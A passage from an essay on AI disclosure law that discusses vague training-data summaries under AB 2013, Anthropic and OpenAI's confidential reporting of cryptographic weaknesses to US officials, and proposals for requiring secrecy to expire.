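A company can also avoid the need for redaction by writing vaguely. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013 groups its systems' data into broad categories, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That may well satisfy the law, but an artist can learn almost nothing from it about whether the company used a particular drawing.

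### The cryptography findings

By the first week of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had told US officials about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, without making the findings public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. No American disclosure law in force appears to have required them to report the weaknesses, since SB 53 covers incidents, not discoveries.

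The secrecy is easy to defend because banks, hospitals and governments take years to replace their encryption, and a published flaw would help attackers immediately. Officials who knew of the problem could still act on it. That week they urged organizations to switch to newer encryption faster, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

But nobody outside the companies and a few agencies can check that there is no immediate threat. Publication made outside review possible for Anthropic's other cryptographic results that week. On November 30 it published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The papers included a new attack, which an independent panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examined. The panel found that the attack did not break the current US standards, though it expected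 the attack to improve. The unpublished findings have had no comparable public review.

The government can also use what it learns to slow research. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography work and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The public has no say in a decision like this if it doesn't know what the weaknesses are.

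Legislators who want disclosure laws to survive in court have good reason to require confidential reports of plain facts. Requiring such reports compels the least speech, protects trade secrets and can be done through an agency with ordinary powers to request information. But the public learns the least from them and must rely on officials who may be too few, may trust developers too much or may want the capability for their own purposes.

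If secrecy had an expiry date, the public would eventually get some of the withheld information. A law could require officials to publish a finding once the affected systems have been fixed, or a test result once the company has retired the model. Congress or a state would have to write that into the law before companies file anything, because under *Monsanto* a promise of secrecy can make later publication a taking.
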